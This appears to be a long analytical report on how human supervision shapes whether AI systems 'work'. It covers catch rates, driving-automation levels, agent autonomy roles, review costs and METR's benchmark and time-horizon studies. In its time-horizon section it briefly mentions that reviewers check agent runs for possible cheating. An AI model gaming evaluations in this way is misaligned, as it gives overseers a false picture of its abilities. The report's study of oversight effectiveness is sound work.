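# Why claims that an AI system "works" depend on the human supervision they assume

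## What it means to say that a supervised AI system works

Many AI systems work under the supervision of a person who can correct them. Drivers watch cars that steer themselves, programmers review code that an AI agent has written, and doctors check a computer's reading of a scan. Someone who says that such a system works may mean the software alone or the software and the person together, and the two can perform very differently. The claim also leaves open how closely the person should watch and how closely they actually do. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators answer these questions differently, so they can reach different conclusions about the same product.

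In a hypothetical office, a program reads 1,000 invoices a month and enters the supplier, the amount and the bank account for each, and a clerk releases the payments. Without a clerk's corrections, the program gets 920 invoices right. According to the manual, the clerk should compare every entry with the scanned original. A clerk who does that fixes 72 of the 80 mistakes, so 992 payments go out correctly. But the clerk in this office has other work, so she compares only the large invoices and approves the rest without checking them. She fixes 24 mistakes, and 944 payments go out correctly.

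If the office can tolerate twenty wrong payments a month, the program works when the clerk follows the manual, but not when it runs unsupervised or as this office actually uses it. The software is the same in all three cases, but the catch rate differs. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects in time (the next section gives the arithmetic).

The figure of 920 is the program's unaided performance, meaning how well it does when nobody can correct it during the task. The other two figures are supervised performance, which includes the effect of the person's corrections. Those two differ because the office has one oversight regime on paper and another in practice. An oversight regime covers who supervises a system, what they can see, when and how they can step in, and how far they actually do. An intervention is any human act that corrects,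 stops, redirects or replaces what the system was doing, such as retyping an amount or holding back a payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers among others, uses the word more widely to include retraining the system, which may improve later results but doesn't correct the invoice being processed. The framework also says that supervisors can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. A clerk who sees the program's entries but not the scans can change an entry but doesn't know enough to tell whether it is wrong.

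People make two kinds of claim about supervised AI systems. One is a capability claim, which states that a system can do a task. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a test score is only evidence for an inference about capability, and that this inference presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means. Any such theory surely has to cover whether success with help counts. Yet evaluators can describe a test in detail and still leave out the helper. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list the background conditions that define the system under test: the means of access, the settings, the auxiliary tools, the computing budget and the hardware. The list doesn't include a supervisor, though people appear elsewhere in the framework as users who exchange messages with the system or dictate its intermediate steps.

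A safety claim is a statement that using a system keeps harm below some level. Its fullest form is the safety case, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given operational context. Higher capability does not always mean less harm. If the 56 mistakes that the busy clerk misses are misspelt supplier names, the payments are sloppy but harmless. But if one of the eight that the diligent clerk misses sends half a million euros to a fraudster, the harm is serious even though accuracy is 99.2%.

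### Three standards of judgment

Most builders of benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare AI systems, test systems without human help. The best reason to do this is that the score then measures only the system's performance. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and a weak system cannot score well because a skilled person helped it. Longer tasks strengthen the case for unaided testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions, and calls instead for human decisions at defined intervention points. If nobody is watching an agent between two of those points, it is working unaided during that time, even if the overall arrangement is called supervised.

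AI systems that score almost the same on their own can need different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits, which pose questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The oversight policy accepted the confident verdicts and sent the rest to human review. Alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability requirement, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Two agents that make equally many mistakes can need different amounts of review because one agent's stated confidence may identify its mistakes better.

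The reviewers in that comparison were partly hypothetical. The method lets an evaluator either measure how often human review gets a case right or declare a figure for it, and the clinical-audit result uses a declared figure. The comparison therefore does not show how a tired clinician would handle the cases sent for review. It belongs with the second way of judging a system, which is by specified supervision, meaning the supervision that the maker's instructions, label or safety argument calls for.

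Makers tend to judge their products this way, as do regulators who assess a product for its intended use. This is reasonable because a maker can design the controls and write the manual but cannot supervise every user, and hardly any product would pass if its maker had to answer for every way of ignoring the instructions. A fixed specification also helps buyers compare products and helps everyone distinguish a faulty product from a careless user. But instructions are easy to write. The maker of the invoice program could require two clerks to check every entry independently, which would raise the specified result without any change to the software.

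Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, prefer to judge a system by the supervision users actually give it, because that is the supervision under which harm happens. Gaube and colleagues therefore measure how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. Having someone in the role is not enough, because supervisors miss wrong outputs, intervene badly and sometimes introduce errors of their own. Badly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test AI agents, cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

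Actual supervision varies from one office to the next and from a quiet week to a busy one, so a figure of 94.4% may reflect the clerk's workload more than the program's performance. This is a fair objection to the standard, but it is a better reason to measure actual supervision in several places than to use the manual's figure instead.

The two supervised standards already conflict on the road. Tesla sells a driving system under the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the system in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the opening notice, reports that Tesla characterises the system as requiring a fully attentive driver at all times. The regulator set out to examine whether the car's unexpected manoeuvres left drivers enough warning and time to respond. Some of the reported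 incidents appeared to involve a lane change into oncoming traffic with little notice. If an attentive driver could not have reacted in time, the specification called for supervision that nobody can give, and a claim that the system works under that supervision is worth little even on Tesla's own terms.

### The driving levels

Tesla's description uses the best-known scale of human supervision, which comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association. Carmakers and regulators use the document as a common vocabulary. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

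| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to respond | Limited |
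| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The main division is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when needed. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the general public, explains that a person using a level 2 system still counts as driving, even with hands off the wheel and no foot on a pedal, but that someone using a system at level 3 or above does not. A level 3 system still needs someone to respond to its requests for help. At level 4 nobody needs to respond as long as the car stays within the conditions its maker has set, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. The system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if necessary.

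The conditions a system operates in matter as much as its level number. Airport shuttles on closed tracks reached level 4 decades ago, because a fixed course behind barriers is easy to drive. A level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. SAE International therefore warns against treating the levels as a ranking in which level 4 is "better" than level 2.

The manufacturer assigns a driving automation level based on what it intends the feature to do, not on test results, and SAE International says that no complete set of tests could verify the level. The level also specifies what supervision a human is supposed to provide, but does not indicate what supervision they actually provide. A driver who stops watching the road is still classed as the driver, despite neglecting that role, and a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still classed as the person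 ready to take over.

A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and takes the wheel when necessary. "A level 4 car drove this route without a crash" may therefore describe a car that drove without help or one whose test driver repeatedly took over to prevent a crash.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, have no equally established scale. A much-cited candidate comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role the agent leaves to its user. The paper works through one example, a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

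A user acting as operator plans and does the research, and the agent summarises a report or suggests some code when asked. A user acting as collaborator drafts a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can take over any part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over the work directly. When the user is an approver, the agent makes contact only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

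Throughout the example the model, the tools, the computer and the request stay the same. Only the role changes. That is the heart of the argument: autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from the question of what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a modest one may run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. It follows that a high benchmark score does not license anyone to remove the supervisor, and that the presence of a supervisor is no proof that the agent is weak. (The three also propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy.)

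Lassiter and Bent use the word differently. They describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which makes it a capability. Even the method that Feng and colleagues sketch for measuring autonomy leans toward treating it as one. A tester runs the agent alone, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent passes, and assigns the level based on how much help it took. If an agent could manage alone but its developer makes it ask permission at each step, the procedure would assign it the highest level of autonomy, although its design gives it a much lower one. The distinction still holds, but how much help an agent needs and how much say its design gives the user are questions that need separate answers.

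*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that the organisation deploying an agent should decide how much autonomy the agent has, and should allow no more than the organisation is prepared to answer for. An accounts department could require approval for every payment an agent makes, even if the developer built the agent to run unsupervised.

The levels on the two scales do not correspond. A level 4 car needs nobody to respond while it drives, whereas a level 4 agent may need an approver's consent. Both scales, however, describe the role a person is designed to have. Feng and colleagues see the risk in this when they ask how an approver can avoid meaningless rubber-stamping, but an agent's level stays the same whether the approver reads each request or approves them without reading.

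Each kind of evidence about whether a supervised AI system works depends on an assumption about supervision. A benchmark usually tests the system without a supervisor. An experiment includes one, often a person who knows that researchers are watching. A crash record reflects whatever supervision the drivers gave, attentive or not, and a maker's safety argument may assume that users follow the instructions. Two studies of the same system can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong. For this reason, this report groups the evidence by kind rather than by product, beginning with the arithmetic that connects a system's errors to the errors that remain after a person has checked its output.

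## How error rates with and without a supervisor are related

The number of wrong payments is the number of mistakes the program makes multiplied by the share the clerk misses. In the invoice office, the program makes 80 mistakes a month. The diligent clerk misses 10% of them, which leaves 8 wrong payments, and the busy clerk misses 70%, which leaves 56.

Clerks also make mistakes of their own. If the diligent clerk changes three correct amounts to wrong ones while she is checking, 11 wrong payments go out instead of 8. The full relation is therefore:

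harm rate with a supervisor = system error rate × (1 − catch rate) + errors the supervisor adds

An "error" here is a mistake that would do harm if nobody stepped in, and all the rates must use the same unit, such as errors per million miles. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say that the failure rate on the road with a test driver includes the rate at which the car's software fails multiplied by the rate at which the driver fails to deal with it.

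Sometimes checking a machine's work hurts performance more than the machine helps. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who oversee industrial plants and aircraft, mentions an experiment in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operator made the decisions anyway, so checking the computer only added to the workload.

### What a supervised record leaves open

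A record of supervised use gives the harm rate, which is the left side of the equation. The right side has three unknowns: the system's error rate, the supervisor's catch rate, and the errors the supervisor adds. Even if the supervisor adds none, infinitely many combinations of error rate and catch rate produce the same harm rate.

Two hypothetical driving systems have drivers who add no errors of their own. Every 10,000 miles, System A makes an error that would cause a crash if uncorrected. Its drivers have to correct it often, and they catch 99.9% of these errors. System B makes such an error only every 100,000 miles, but its drivers are less alert and catch 99%.

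| Over 10 million miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-bound errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the drivers catch | 999 | 99 |
| Crashes with a driver | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes without a driver | 1,000 | 100 |

Without drivers, System A would crash ten times as often as System B, but the two look equally good when judged only by their crash records with drivers. More miles would not reveal this difference, because they would make the estimate of the harm rate more precise without separating the two factors behind it.

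If drivers add no errors, the number of crashes on record is a lower limit on the number of harmful errors the system alone makes. But anyone who wants to remove the driver needs an upper limit, which the crash record doesn't give.

A count of drivers' interventions would help estimate how often the car would crash unsupervised, since every error that would lead to a crash ends in either an intervention or a crash. But drivers also take over when the car would have managed by itself, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Someone therefore has to judge or simulate each case to determine whether the intervention prevented a crash.

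### Why the catch rate is not a constant

An evaluator who has measured the catch rate once can use it to estimate the unsupervised error rate from any supervised record only if the catch rate stays the same when the system improves. There are good reasons to expect that it won't.

Bainbridge's best-known reason is that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance for this. Designers therefore need an automatic alarm to detect unlikely faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often on purpose would give operators more to notice, but they would stop trusting it.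 *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which borrows the idea for tests on language models, also describes it as well documented that people become less likely to detect a signal as signals get rarer and the watch gets longer.

An operator who has spent months watching a plant run itself also loses the fine timing that manual control needs, and may overcorrect when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

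The share of errors a supervisor catches can also fall without the supervisor getting tired or losing skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two influences on this share. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily the supervisor calls an output wrong.

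In the textbook version of the theory, each output gives the supervisor an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of correct outputs follow a bell curve with its centre at 0. Impressions of wrong outputs follow the same curve, shifted up by a distance d′ (the sensitivity, in standard deviations). The supervisor objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

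d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds that an output is correct, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss.

Suppose that the supervisor's sensitivity, d′, is 2, that one output in ten is wrong, and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The odds of a correct output are 9 to 1, so β is 1 and the best threshold is 1. The supervisor catches 84% of the errors. If the system improves until only one output in a hundred is wrong, the odds become 99 to 1, β becomes 11, and the best threshold rises to about 2.2. With the same sensitivity, the supervisor now catches only 42% of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, the system's errors fall from 100 to 10, but the errors the supervisor misses fall only from about 16 to 6. Keeping the old threshold would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but would also raise 157 false alarms.

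The example shows that the catch rate can fall without supervisors becoming careless. It also suggests that telling supervisors to be more suspicious will mostly produce more catches along with more false alarms, whereas better sensitivity raises catches and lowers false alarms. Gaube and colleagues list several things that make errors harder to notice, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in training or motivation. Designers can control some of these, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds inconsistent evidence on whether training supervisors or showing them confidence scores helps. The same paper does cite cases in which human operators identified a machine's errors.

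The person and the system may also miss the same things. Suppose the diligent clerk catches 95% of mistakes on clean scans but only 40% on smudged ones, and one invoice in ten is smudged. If the program's 80 mistakes were spread evenly across all invoices, she would catch about 72 and miss 8. But smudged scans are hard for software too, and if 60 of the 80 mistakes are on them, she catches only 43 and 37 wrong payments go out. A catch rate measured on one set of errors can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the same clerk works equally hard.

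This problem is worst where a system exists because people do the task poorly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that these same people often end up overseeing the system, for instance in parts of medical diagnosis. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because if human judgement isn't good enough to make the decision, the monitor has no sound basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept. That seems too strong as a general rule, since she allows that a person can still judge at a more general level whether a decision is acceptable. A clerk who can't read a smudged account number, for example, may still know that the supplier has never had a bank account abroad.

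Finally, a supervisor may not have enough time to react. If 5% of the car errors that would cause a crash develop too fast for even an alert driver to catch, the catch rate cannot exceed 95%. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no such preparation. For failures that develop within seconds, she argues that the response has to be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

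Software agents usually give a reviewer more time to step in than a car does, but the reviewer can still have too much to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the capacity for oversight depends on the reviewer's workload and the evidence available. It cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs give a reviewer less to check at once.

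Koopman and Osyk conclude that keeping a road test safe can become harder for the supervisor as the software matures. Suppose a System C makes an error that would cause a crash only once in a million miles, but its drivers have grown so used to its reliability that they catch just 80% of these errors. It crashes once in 5 million miles, twice as often as System A, although its software makes a hundredth as many errors. Better software eventually outweighs worse supervision, since a system that made such an error once in 100 million miles would crash less often than any of the three even if its driver caught none. The difficult stage comes before that, when the system is reliable enough to make the driver less attentive but still needs the driver's help.

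### How ISO 26262 builds in the driver

Carmakers rely on human catches even when they design individual parts. ISO 26262, the international standard *Road vehicles*, deals with harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it list what could go wrong and in which driving situations, then rate each combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
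- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It rates how well the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but when all three ratings are at least 1, adding them gives the same result. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that could kill someone (3) in a common situation (4) therefore needs level D if drivers cannot control it (3), but only level B if they can control it easily (1).

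Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) analysed such a case for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. Lane centring steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. One hazard is that it switches off without warning. For a level 2 car, the analysts rated this hazard level B with an engaged driver and level D with a driver who was not engaged, although the equipment and the fault were the same. If severity and exposure stay at their highest ratings, the sum implies that controllability went from C1 to C3.

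The higher rating calls for a different design. With an engaged driver, the system may switch itself off as soon as it detects a fault, because the driver can steer. If the driver is not engaged, the system has to keep steering until the driver has been warned and has had time to respond, or else slow down and steer to the side of the road. Doing either may require backup components that keep working after the first fault.

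A driver's attention does not lower every rating. Even assuming an engaged driver, the analysts gave level D to the hazard that the system steers the car out of its lane. According to NHTSA's more detailed report on lane centring, the analysis of this hazard assumes no limit on how hard the system can turn the wheel.

Brewer and colleagues treated a disengaged driver as foreseeable misuse, which a designer has to plan for, because they did not think that a level 2 driver would always be ready to take over at once. They cited reports of misuse and simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later after a spell of automated driving. NHTSA's detailed report identifies a danger in switching lane centring off when the driver is disengaged, because there may then be nobody steering. This weakens the objection that makers should not all have to design for the worst drivers when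 a car could monitor attention and switch the system off for inattentive ones.

Engineers also make assumptions about the driver when they design car parts that have nothing to do with automation. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a component can generally be less reliable if a competent driver is expected to compensate when it fails, such as by pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails or keeping control after a tyre bursts. A company that converts an ordinary car to drive itself has to make its software do the same, and may not know what the original engineers expected of the driver. Aircraft designers have made similar assumptions about how pilots will respond, most notoriously for the Boeing 737 MAX.

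### When supervision saves time

Checking a system takes time as well as attention, and a similar formula shows when the effort pays off. A person writes a prompt, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

time with the system = prompting + review + (1 − acceptance rate) × doing it by hand

Suppose a programming task takes 60 minutes by hand, the prompt takes 5 minutes, and the programmer accepts half of the results. The expected cost of redoing rejected work is 30 minutes. With a 20-minute review the total is 55 minutes, which saves 5. With a 30-minute review it is 65, which loses 5. The system saves time only if prompting and review together take less than the acceptance rate multiplied by the time by hand, which is 30 minutes here. (How fast programmers really are with such tools is a matter for experiments.)

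OpenAI researchers used nearly the same formula with measured values. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, asked experts to compare AI models' work with that of human professionals. Their estimate of the time for one attempt is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the expert's review time, w is the share of tasks on which the model wins the comparison, and H is the time by hand. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109.

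GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes per task, which made it 90 times as fast as the professionals before anybody checked its work. But it won only 39% of comparisons, so the expected total was about 360 minutes, or 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. The older GPT-4o won 12.5%, and using it was slower than working by hand. With these review times, a model has to win more than about 28% of comparisons to save any time. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if review still took 109 minutes.

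The two formulas count slightly different things. GDPval includes the model's running time but not the time a person needs to write the prompt. It also assumes that every result judged worse than the professional's must be redone from scratch. This is harsh, because when other experts rated such results from GPT-5, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that retries should go better than their formula assumes, because the professional would adjust the prompt and get faster at reviewing.

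Both formulas, however, assume that the reviewer catches every fault that matters. They assign no cost to faults in a result the reviewer has accepted. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very expensive in some fields. In their follow-up, experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If the reviewer notices such a failure, the only loss is the time to redo the task.

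Reviewers may not always notice faults. The experts in GDPval agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. This doesn't measure how often reviewers catch faults, because preferring one piece of work to another is different from spotting a fault, but it suggests that whether work counts as "accepted" is less certain than the formula requires.

Missed faults add another term to the total: acceptance rate × share of accepted results with a missed fault × time to find and repair the fault. In the programming example, suppose that one accepted result in twenty contains a fault that takes 200 minutes to find and repair later. This adds an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × 200, or 5 minutes, which cancels the whole gain from the 20-minute review. That review was better than the 30-minute one only on the assumption that it caught as many faults.

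Chatrath and colleagues judge time and errors together. They set a reliability target, then look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it, counting the cost of both the agent and the human review. Which policy is cheapest still depends on how good the reviewers are.

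## Benchmarks that run the system without a supervisor

To work out what a supervisor contributes, we first need to know how often the system fails when nobody corrects it, and that number usually comes from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets a report and a copy of the project's code, and works until it submits a change. Nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. A program then runs tests written by the developers who originally solved the problem, and the change passes or fails.

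This set-up leaves out the colleague who would look at a first attempt and point out that the fix belongs in a different file. Without that comment, an agent may fail a task it was close to finishing, so the score understates what it could achieve with help. The set-up also leaves out the reviewer who would reject a change even though it passes the tests, which check only what their writers thought of checking. As a result, the score overstates the share of work that anybody would use. It isn't possible to tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

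Flaws in a benchmark can also raise or lower its scores. In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the lack of a human reviewer matters. It recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Maintainers decide which changes enter an open-source project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and accepted each one or requested further work. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The agents used four Anthropic models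 and OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025.

Reviewers differ in taste, so they would reject some changes whoever wrote them. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its normalised score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test results need no such adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

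On average, the maintainers' normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment is crude because it assumes that maintainers turn down good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones, and because it relies on a small sample of 47 changes. Given sampling error, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which puts the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. In a side check of 27 problems, the tests had rejected valid work on only one, but METR didn't choose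 those problems at random. If wrongly strict tests are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap is smaller, though it probably wouldn't disappear.

The maintainers' complaints ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, test scores clearly rose, but the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly did. Many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance also depended on the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and the evidence was weaker still when it looked only at models that had been the best available at their release.

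METR lists several limits. The study covered part of one benchmark and used one set of software to run the agents. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a submitted change, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, and later models may do better.

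The most important limit is that the agents had only one attempt. In an ordinary project, they would have received comments on rejected work and revised it, as human developers usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers judged the work but did not supervise it, so both the 58% and the 33% are unaided performance, measured by two different standards.

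METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives some idea of how much help was needed. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault they were looking for, such as missing documentation or inadequate tests of its own.

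But the reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to finish the work. For the four changes that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original developers. For all 15, it was 42 minutes. So an agent that scored zero by the stricter standard could still leave a person with much less to do. The estimates are rough because they come from METR's staff, who didn't know the code as well as its developers, and they exclude the time spent writing a prompt and reviewing the result. The tasks came from METR's trial of developer speed, which directly tested whether such help saves time. Both projects are large and mature, with high standards for documentation and testing. A small team writing an internal tool might have accepted some of the changes.

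### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

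chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half (the 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

If an agent has a horizon of eight hours and a b of 1, the formula gives it an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. A 50% success rate may be useful to someone who can check the results, but if no one can check them, the user may need 99%, and then the eight-hour figure is of little use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

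The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people. The professionals who set the human times didn't know the projects beforehand (METR compares them to new hires or freelancers), so someone familiar with the code might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner.

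Nobody helps the agent during a run, but people prepare it beforehand and review some of its runs afterwards. METR's staff first try a new model on a separate set of practice tasks, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and adjust that software to remove spurious failures. After the runs, reviewers examine those in which the agent may have cheated and decide the final scores. A company that simply switches the agent on gets neither the preparation nor the check for cheating.

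In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

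The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November update added much longer tasks, partly to deal with this. Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent.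 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The choice of grader can matter even more. In the maintainer study, METR calculated horizons from the same agents' work using both the tests and the maintainers' judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The exact ratio is uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large difference reliable. The November update included some work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

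Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of the complex coding tasks for running trained models.

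Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that the horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. He got that number by converting a general capability index into time horizons, so it deserves less weight than the 46%. A success rate "without human help" can also understate what the agent could do alone if researchers sometimes step in when it would have managed, just as drivers sometimes take over from a car that was in no trouble. Even so, 46% success on tasks of a few hours is far short of a week-long horizon.

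### Grading by a human standard

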